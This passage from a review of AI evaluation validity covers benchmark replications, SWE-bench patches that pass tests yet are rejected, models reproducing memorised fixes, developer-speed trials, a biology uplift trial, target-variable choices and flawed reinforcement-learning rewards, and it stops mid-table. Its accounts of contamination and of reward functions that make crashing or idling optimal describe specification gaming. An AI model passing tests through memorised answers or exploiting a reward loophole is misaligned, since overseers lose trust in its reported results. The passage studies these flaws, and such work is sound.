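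The usual defence is that most research papers compare learning methods and don't certify products. Hutchinson and colleagues largely accept this, and say that accuracy on data from the same source as the training data is an unsurprising choice for such comparisons. But they worry that developers of real applications borrow the same evaluation methods. These developers may never find out how errors are distributed among different groups of users, since the papers reviewed rarely broke results down and none included a fairness analysis.

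More recent evidence gives little sign that reporting has improved. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The comparable share in the older sample is between 16% and 29%, depending on how many papers reported both significance and error bars. The two samples contain different kinds of paper, so they can't establish a trend. Bean and colleagues also found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query to answer someone's question.

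## Comparisons of test scores with results outside the test

To find out whether a high benchmark score predicts success outside the test, researchers have to compare it with a separate result, as they did for the sepsis model. That result might be accuracy on new data, a programmer's judgment of some code, or what people achieve with a model's help. Some benchmark scores predict such results well.

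### Rankings that held up on new pictures

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Some models might have climbed the rankings only because they suited those test pictures. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by collecting pictures from the original sources and repeating the labelling process. They then tested a decade's worth of models on 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

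Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, while AlexNet, a famous early network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. A straight line described the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

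Two models that originally scored 70% and 80% would therefore score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new pictures, and the better model's lead would grow from 10 percentage points to about 11.

That pattern is hard to explain by over-tuning. Later models had undergone more tuning, so their accuracy should have fallen the most, but it fell the least. Recht and colleagues also found that models almost exactly matched their original accuracy when the new test contained only the easiest of the candidate pictures. The drop therefore came mostly from small differences in how people selected the pictures. An accuracy of 83% was a poor guide to accuracy on other photographs, even very similar ones, but a model's lead over another carried over to the new pictures.

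The statistical guarantee described earlier covers models that are finished before anyone sees a test score. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, contestants submit predictions, see a score, adjust their model and try again, often many times. The score they see comes from one part of the test data, and their score on a hidden part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

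They found little sign that contestants had tuned their models to the visible part. In 33 of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the two scores matched closely, and in the other, the organisers had not properly randomised the split. Among the top tenth of submissions, two more contests had sizeable gaps, one with data from only seven people and the other with a visible test of just 90 cases. Elsewhere, any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. These results are encouraging about reusing a test, but both parts of the data came from the same source, so the study can't show how the models would do on data from other sources.

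ImageNet rankings carry over less well to tasks that are less like ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that ImageNet supports claims about rankings better than claims about error rates, because models that do well on it also tend to do well on other image-classification benchmarks. *BioBench* (2025) tested whether the rankings carry over to nine scientific image tasks, using 46 models. The rank correlation with ImageNet was 0.55, and in about 22% of pairs the model with the higher ImageNet score did worse on the scientific tasks. Among models that scored above 75% on ImageNet, the correlation fell to 0.42 and the share of misranked pairs rose to 30%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. ImageNet scores would therefore give a biologist only limited help in choosing between two leading models.

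The 2019 results also predate today's chatbots and their problems with contamination. Image researchers could check their scores many times, but their models did not usually train on the test pictures.

### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent reads the description of a problem and writes a patch (a change to the code), and software runs tests on the result. In an actual project, a maintainer would also have to accept the patch. METR (2026) had four active maintainers from three of these projects review 296 patches by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 problems, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests.

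The maintainers did not know who had written each patch, and METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

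Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, faults that an agent might well correct if asked. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and says newer models might do better. There was some evidence that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only the best model at each date.

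Tests can also reject good work. This looked rare in METR's study, where maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found an acceptable patch for only one of them. It looked much more common in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which examined 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the review found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a sound patch that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

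The two results are compatible, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model found difficult, and faulty tests can make a problem difficult. Even if every other problem were sound, the roughly 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of the original fix or problem description word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting that the tests required but the problem description omitted, and recalled the software release that introduced it. The faulty tests therefore made the benchmark partly a test of memory, because a model that remembered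 the original fix could meet requirements that a solver without that memory would have to guess.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score about 70%. At least ten points of the 80.3% must therefore come from broken tasks, either because their tests were too lenient or because the models guessed or remembered what the tests required.

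### Developers' speed and their impressions of it

A patch that a maintainer accepts may still save nobody any time. METR has tested this with experienced open-source developers, who list tasks from their own projects and learn at random whether they may use AI on each one. The first trial, in early 2025, had 16 developers. The second began in August 2025, and METR (2026) reported its results the following February, based on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

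| Trial | Developers | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The slowdown in the first trial surprised METR and outside experts because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that the developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Their own impressions were no better a guide than the benchmark.

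METR considers the second set of results unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

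The answer also depends on what counts as output. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes research at MIT and the Wharton School on more than 100,000 developers. With agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741% and proposed changes by 65%, but software releases rose by only 20%. The researchers attribute the gap to later stages, such as review, that still depend on people. A company that measured only lines of code would greatly overestimate the increase in software releases.

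The figures in METR's November 2026 report on AI research at Anthropic vary similarly. Staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. METR itself estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

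### Novices in a laboratory

By mid-2025, the leading models were outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. Governments and AI companies worried that such models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for their scores on written biology tests. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to these models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI.

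The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.76). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

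The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its results are therefore evidence against a very large benefit, but do little to show whether there was a modest one.

Several things could explain the gap between the written test scores and the laboratory results. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include all the necessary details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks, and participants with AI requested the right materials no more often than those without it. Some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are also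 hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, but those who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a benchmark study and a field study can each be sound but still fail to support an argument when combined, because they concern different things. The written tests measure how a model answers an expert's questions, while the trial measures what a novice does with access to a model. Inferring the second from the first requires separate evidence that novices can obtain and use the answers. Reynolds gives an example from law, where vendors advertised research tools as free of invented content because the tools looked up real documents. A later evaluation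 found invented content in the responses to more than 17% of queries.

Trials have weaknesses that benchmarks don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several, including participants in the comparison group who use AI anyway and models that change partway through. Both happened here on a small scale. Four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions, and GPT-5 became available to the AI group on day 28. The guidelines also set a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for claiming a new causal effect. METR's first trial, whose interval for the slowdown began at 2%, would probably not meet that standard either.

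A trial's results also go out of date quickly. The models that Hong and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and the researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that newer models could do. Another trial like this one would take months, while a written test can be rerun on a new model within days.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Most of these comparisons suggest that tests overstate AI's abilities, but tests can also understate them, as the overly strict coding tests did. Developers often test customer-service agents with another language model playing the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues compared such simulated customers with real ones in four countries. The simulated customers led to overestimates of agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimates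 on hard ones. Switching from one simulated customer to another changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

A test's reference answers can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. At first it seemed to have failed on several more, but when the researchers consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Every corrected solution matched the model's.

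Errors like these matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of a test's official answers are wrong. A model that solves 60% of the problems will be marked wrong on about 42%, and only about one in 18 of those marks will be unfair. A model that solves 98% will be marked wrong on about 6%, and two-thirds of those marks will be unfair. Its maker might spend months trying to fix apparent failures that mostly come from mistakes in the answer key. Chandra and colleagues note that some other physics benchmarks may be marked inaccurately, which could be one reason models score lower on them.

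The score of 49 out of 50 is strong evidence that the model can do such calculations, although each agent attempted the set only once. It doesn't show that the model can do physics research unaided. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a well-defined calculation only late in a project, after deciding which theory to study and which question to ask. In their experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when they get stuck. They acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that other physicists' experiences may differ.

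### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the closest thing to a perfect test. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have recently solved several important open problems. Some of the solutions come with formal proofs, which can be checked this way. One settles the "dying percolation conjecture" that a random network has no infinite connected piece at the exact threshold above which one appears. Another concerns the Navier–Stokes problem of whether a smooth fluid flow always stays smooth under the standard equations. In September 2026, OpenAI released its answer, that the flow can break down in finite time, with a formal proof.

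A coding test runs a program on a few inputs, so a bad program can pass. A formal proof covers every case in its theorem. People still need to check the theorem's statement, because the computer would also accept a proof of a badly worded one. The Navier–Stokes problem has an official statement because a prize depends on it, so specialists can check the formal version against that statement. If the two match and the proof passes the computer's check, there is very little doubt that the stated task was done.

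In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Artur Avila, Manjul Bhargava, Pierre Deligne and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argue that AI companies are harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because a person usually had to find new ideas and then explain them to colleagues, but a model can produce a correct proof that nobody has yet understood.

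Knowing that a theorem is true is useful in itself because other mathematicians can build on it. A proof also gives people something to study. After AI helped disprove the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, Alon, Bloom, Gowers and other mathematicians wrote a commentary, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). Leder has also written a guide to the Lean version of the percolation proof.

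These examples suggest that people can gain understanding from an AI proof, at least when specialists study it closely. They are less reassuring about how the next generation will learn. Chandra and colleagues observe that some of their physics problems would until recently have been good first projects, giving young researchers both training and an original result. Now a supervisor can assign them only as exercises. The medallists' worry would be more convincing if fewer people mastered the methods of their field, and less so if mathematicians used ideas from AI proofs in their own work. These proofs are only months old, so it is too early to know.

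## How practitioners choose targets, rewards and tests

Many of the gaps between scores and results described so far began when somebody decided what to predict, reward or measure. A few researchers have watched people make these decisions or asked how they made them. Their studies are small, but they show in fair detail how reasonable people end up with poor proxies.

### One project's changing target

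In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a project at a company they call CarCorp. CarCorp sold car dealers "leads", the details of people who wanted a loan but had bad credit or little credit history. One of the researchers spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at CarCorp's parent company and interviewing its staff.

CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some staff thought quality depended on the person's salary, while others thought it depended on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was a person a dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became predicting which dealer was most likely to finance each person. The obvious target variable was the dealers' financing decisions.

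CarCorp processed nearly two million leads that year, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved. The data scientists said they couldn't match people to dealers without that information, so the team turned to credit scores, which strongly affect approval. US law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent. It had approximate ranges for about 100,000 leads, and the team planned to predict the range for everyone else.

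These ranges came from several suppliers and overlapped. One supplier might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. The target became whether the score was above or below 500. This removed most of the overlaps, but many leads were in the 476 to 525 range, so their scores could be on either side of 500. The best models did little better than chance. Free tax data didn't help, and the team couldn't tell whether paid credit data would help without buying it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

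Each change had a practical reason, and at every stage the team could say it was improving lead quality. But the versions would have treated borrowers very differently. Under the matching plan, most people would have had some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the last plan, a person with a score of 480 might have reached none, even if dealers had lent to similar people before. Passi and Barocas report that the staff never explicitly debated these consequences. They don't conclude that matching was fairer, since it would have reproduced any bias in the dealers' past decisions.

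The project ended because the model couldn't predict its target, not because anyone had decided the target was wrong. If the final model had been accurate, the team might well have used it without checking it against what dealers did. Passi and Barocas chose this case because the changes of target were especially visible, but they saw similar changes in several of the company's other projects.

### What data scientists trade against validity

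Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about targets they had chosen in the past. The interviewees were balancing five criteria:

- validity, or whether the target captures what it is supposed to
- how accurately a model can predict it
- simplicity
- portability, or whether the same definition would work in another school or hospital
- the resources it would need

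The practitioners interviewed were often stricter about predictive performance than about validity. One would proceed with a project only if the model's AUC reached 0.7. Validity has no single number like this, which makes it easier to compromise on.

An academic researcher, for example, wanted to predict health complications in people with diabetes. The first target, a heart condition, was hard to predict, so the researcher switched to a measure of kidney function that was closely related to the available biomarkers. But some of these biomarkers were also closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome. A good score might have shown only that the model had been given part of the answer, as Epic's sepsis model was when doctors ordered antibiotics. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new prediction method, but would have worried more about it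 in a clinic.

Practitioners also sometimes choose a simpler measure over one they consider more valid. An analyst at an education company built a model that combined several signs of pupils' engagement, and thought it was more valid than any single sign. But the company's engineers and product managers distrusted the model when it contradicted their beliefs about new features, so the analyst went back to a single outcome that was easier to explain.

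Improvisation sometimes worked well. A team developing maths-tutoring software wanted to know whether changes to its lessons helped weak readers, but had reading-test scores from only a small fraction of schools. Its head of data science didn't want to take up more of the pupils' time with tests, so the team trained a model to estimate reading ability from how pupils worked through an early lesson, then checked the estimates against the scores it had. Using these estimates, it found that the changes had helped weak readers a great deal. The evidence for this target is better than for the kidney measure because the team checked it against a separate measure. The head of data science still considered it imperfect, and would have been stricter about something like university admissions.

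People choose tests in much the same way. A team at a company that marks school essays automatically adopted the most common measure of accuracy in its field. The model that did best on this measure almost never gave an essay the top mark of six. This mattered because some pupils submit 30 to 60 attempts hoping for a perfect score. The team switched to a measure that balanced accuracy against giving pupils some chance of the top mark.

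Only one interviewee described abandoning a project over a flaw in its design. The model was meant to find patients at risk of coeliac disease among everyone who came to a general clinic, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, so there was little evidence about everyone else. The data scientist noticed this, couldn't find a solution and stopped the project. Later the same person found an established biostatistics method that suited the problem. So whether a team notices or fixes a bad target can depend on what one member happens to have read.

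Guerdan and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their professional networks, and most of the examples are the interviewees' recollections of their own work. Data scientists who agree to an hour-long interview about target variables may also think about them more carefully than most.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

Reinforcement learning gives designers more freedom, because they write the reward themselves instead of finding it in existing records. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. All eight author teams that explained their design process had used trial and error. They wrote a reward as a weighted sum of several terms, trained a car on it, watched how it drove, and adjusted the terms or weights until they were satisfied.

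Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both totals for nine of the rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total.

Designers can easily set a collision penalty too low. Suppose a reward gives one point for every 100 metres of progress and deducts 10 points for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 40, while a parked car scores zero. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the crashed car's score to −50, below the parked car's. But a completed trip scores 100, so a car that crashes halfway on two out of three trips still averages zero, the same as a parked car.

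The researchers also compared the nine rewards with their rough estimate of how often drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers crash. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving could score better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, to which real safety standards don't apply.

Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic crash penalty can teach a car never to move, because it crashes often early in training. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the car improves. In the papers they reviewed, however, the lenient penalty was a fixed part of the reward.

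At least 13 of the 19 rewards also included hints about how to drive, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane. Such hints can change which behaviour is best, as the theory of reward shaping predicts. The researchers studied the papers behind eight of these 13 rewards in detail, and none of those papers separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe.

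Trial and error probably also did some good. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in this literature, perhaps because designers had noticed and removed them. They think it is reasonable to revise a reward when the designer learns something about what the task requires by watching an agent. They object to changing the statement of the task just because a particular algorithm then learns it better.

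### Thirty people and a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested whether trial and error produces correct rewards. They first surveyed 24 experienced users of reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward this way. Then they gave 30 other people an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty.

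The grid has food in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. In each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and only drinking at the water cures this. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

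One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This seems sensible, because a thirsty agent can't eat. It led to the rewards in the last column:

| Agent's state | Score on the actual task | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
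| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids. An agent that sets out for the food has about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it gets thirsty. If it does, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the walk there. It then eats for about nine steps at 1 point each before thirst returns, and loses about 9 points walking back to the water. It gains roughly 2.7 points in 27 steps, when it could have gained about 8.1 by staying at the water and drinking.

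The best policy under this reward is therefore to drink forever, which scores zero on the actual task. The participant ranked the best and worst states correctly but gave a small positive reward to a state where the agent could stay indefinitely. Under the task's own scoring, waiting at the water earns nothing, so the trip is worth making.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward, using the participant's own discount factor, so a weak learning algorithm could not explain a failure. Sixteen of the 30 rewards (53%) failed to encode the task, meaning that the best behaviour under them fell short in at least one layout. Five failed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, and the other 11 failed only when the corners were opposite and the walk was longer.

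Participants could easily have missed this. The software placed the food and water at random each time a participant trained an agent. If every layout was equally likely, two-thirds of training runs would have had the food and water in neighbouring corners. A participant who tested their final reward only once would then probably have seen only the easier case.

The researchers also asked participants to think aloud. Most (83%) set rewards by judging how good each state was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant noticed the problem, saying that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", yet Booth and colleagues list a reward function from the same person that gives this state 0.5 points. That reward function works only when the food and water are close together.

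Almost all participants (97%) added hints to the reward, although all the available algorithms could have learned from the task's own score. On average, participants tried 4.1 different rewards. Some adjustments corrected an error they had spotted, while others were closer to guesswork.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works well only with the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues checked for this among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, retraining agents on all of their rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 participants (68%), an earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. When agents were trained with the DDQN algorithm, one participant's submitted reward gave about 0.2 steps without hunger per 200-step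 run, while a reward the participant had tried earlier gave about 28.

The 68% figure is better evidence that rewards transfer poorly between algorithms than that the participants chose badly. An earlier reward counted as clearly better if it gained four more steps per run with any one of the three algorithms. The test also didn't use the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen, with which the submitted reward might have been the best.

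A larger experiment supports that interpretation. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the actual task. They then changed only the learning rate, which controls how much the agent adjusts after each experience, and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.11, so a given pair of rewards kept the same order only about 56% of the time. Rankings under different algorithms were also mostly unrelated, although those for PPO and A2C were somewhat more similar, and both algorithms did best with the task's own score.

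Research results can be misleading if researchers tune a reward using their own algorithm and then test a rival on it, because their algorithm has an advantage that may have nothing to do with its quality. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward that defines the task and stays fixed, and another that helps a particular algorithm learn.

Many of the 30 participants were less experienced than "expert" suggests. They came from four US universities, seven were undergraduates, and passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Professionals with more time and colleagues to check their work might do better. But the participants' task was much easier than most professionals' work, because the world was tiny and the researchers had told them the exact measure of success.

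### How people without AI expertise compare

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, gave a similar job to people who were mostly new to AI. Participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They then had to specify each behaviour both as a goal, a list of facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, a table of points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true.

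The researchers had expected goals to be easier to get right than rewards. In the main experiment, 15 participants got 47% of rewards right but only 18% of goals. Their goals often included facts that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts it down. Five new participants watched videos that showed when facts stopped being true, and got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right, a difference of one answer in 15. In a third version, with 15 people and a simpler kind of reward, participants got 67% of both goals and rewards right.

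The experts in Hungry Thirsty also got 47% of their rewards right, but the match is a coincidence. Rani and colleagues' tasks involved no chance events, the agents couldn't get stuck in loops, and each reward only had to reproduce one behaviour that the participant had just watched. In Hungry Thirsty, a reward had to work in 12 layouts, the agent became thirsty at random, and small rewards could add up over 200 steps. Giving points for each moment that looks good can be enough in tasks like Rani and colleagues', but it often fails in tasks like Hungry Thirsty.

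The two studies are therefore compatible. Booth and colleagues note that earlier research found the same short-sighted approach in non-experts who trained agents by giving them feedback. Expertise may do little to remove this habit, which may rarely show in simple tasks. Rani and colleagues found only that people wrote rewards about as well as goals. At least a quarter of each were wrong in every version, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

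How easy people found the task was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the main experiment, their goals were wrong more often than their rewards, even though 87% of participants found goals easier to specify. Rewards also took about 80% longer to write and felt like more work.

### What engineers say about failed projects

Sometimes the misunderstanding begins before an engineer writes anything. RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) draws on interviews with data scientists and engineers in industry and academia. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* gives the number of people interviewed as 65. RAND groups the causes of failure in industry under leadership, technical staff, data, infrastructure and technology that isn't ready. Its first recommendation is to make sure technical staff understand a project's purpose and setting.

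One problem the report describes is a measure of success that doesn't match what the organisation wants. In an example that ITPro quotes, a company's leaders ask for the price that will sell the most items when they need the one with the greatest profit margin. Profit margin is a risky target too, because a model that maximised only the margin on each item would set a price so high that hardly anyone would buy one.

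Most of the industry interviewees were engineers without management roles, so the interviews may overstate how often leaders are to blame, as Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out. If asked about the same projects, executives might have blamed engineers who didn't understand the business.

Small groups of volunteers can show that a practice exists and how it goes wrong, but they are much less useful for estimating how common it is. Even if the 24 people in Booth and colleagues' survey had been a random sample, the 92% who used trial and error would be compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 98%. For the 53% of rewards that failed, the range would be about 36% to 70%. These ranges account only for chance, not for differences between students and professionals, or between researchers who answer questions about their rewards and those who don't. The survey and the correspondence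 with the driving researchers produced nearly the same result, so together they make a stronger case that trial and error is common in reinforcement learning than either source does alone.

RAND also cites outside estimates that as many as 80% of AI projects fail, about twice the rate for other technology projects. Even if these estimates are right, they don't measure how often people choose bad targets. CarCorp's project would count as a failure, although the company stopped it before the model could affect any borrowers. The health-cost algorithm would probably count as a success, because it predicted its target well and sold widely.

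## Why these choices are left to people, and what happens when they are automated

Once CarCorp's data scientists had a target variable, software could have done much of the remaining work. Programs can try many kinds of model, adjust their settings and keep the one that predicts best. Researchers call this automated machine learning, or AutoML. Karmaker Santu, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Level-wise Taxonomic Perspective on Automated Machine Learning to Date and Beyond*, sorted such software into seven levels:

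| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific; a programmer writes the learning algorithm | Python |
| 1 | Runs a basic learning algorithm | A simple decision-tree program |
| 2 | Offers separate tools for training models and comparing them | Scikit-learn |
| 3 | Trains and compares models in one search | Auto-WEKA |
| 4 | Also builds the model's inputs from raw data | ML Bazaar |
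| 5 | Also builds labelled examples for a given prediction task | ComposeML |
| 6 | Also formulates the task and recommends results | None |

They found one tool at level 5 and none at level 6. A level 5 tool could turn the hypothetical school's attendance registers into training labels, but only after someone had decided to predict which pupils would miss 10% of days.

Software can easily list possible targets. Karmaker Santu and colleagues used US flight records from 2015, which contain seven kinds of delay. A program could predict the total, average, smallest or largest delay of each kind. With five ways to group the flights, such as by airline or airport, that makes 140 tasks. If the program can also restrict a task to flights with one kind of delay above or below a threshold, there are 2,100 tasks, without counting different threshold values.

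Finding the useful prediction tasks is the hard part. Some possible tasks make no sense, such as predicting how many of an airline's flights will arrive before they depart. Others make sense but suit only some users, since an airport's analyst and an airline's analyst worry about different flights. The researchers suggested scoring each task on whether it makes sense, whether the user likes it, its value to the business, and whether there are enough examples to learn from. Software can count examples, but the researchers thought an experienced person was probably the best judge of business value. They left open how to combine the four scores.

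### How far language models have moved the line

Language-model agents have automated more of the work below level 6. According to *AgentX* (2026), a paper on agents that improve recommender systems, software that uses language models to automate the pipeline still leaves the choice of task and measure of success largely to people. More advanced agents run their own experiments, but mainly to improve a metric someone else chose. On the six-level scale in *Data Agents* (2026), only agents at the top two levels look for problems worth solving.

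In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers of an open AI model rated how independently AI did each part of their work, on a scale of 1 to 5. They rated running experiments at level 4, meaning that AI plans and carries out work towards objectives people set. The scale includes level 5, where AI also chooses the objectives, only as a reference point.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether current models can work out what to predict. In one of their three settings, child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports to investigate, so they need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody investigates. Past records can understate this risk because investigations sometimes prevent another report. Suppose that 40% of children with similar histories would be reported again without an investigation and 20% with one. If workers investigated 80%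 of these children, only 24% would be reported again. A model trained on all the records would predict 24%, making it look much safer to leave these children's reports uninvestigated than it is.

One remedy is to train only on children whom nobody investigated. This works if the records include everything that influenced both the workers' decisions and the children's risk. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write the code for such predictions, and counted how often the code dealt with the problem correctly:

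| Information in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
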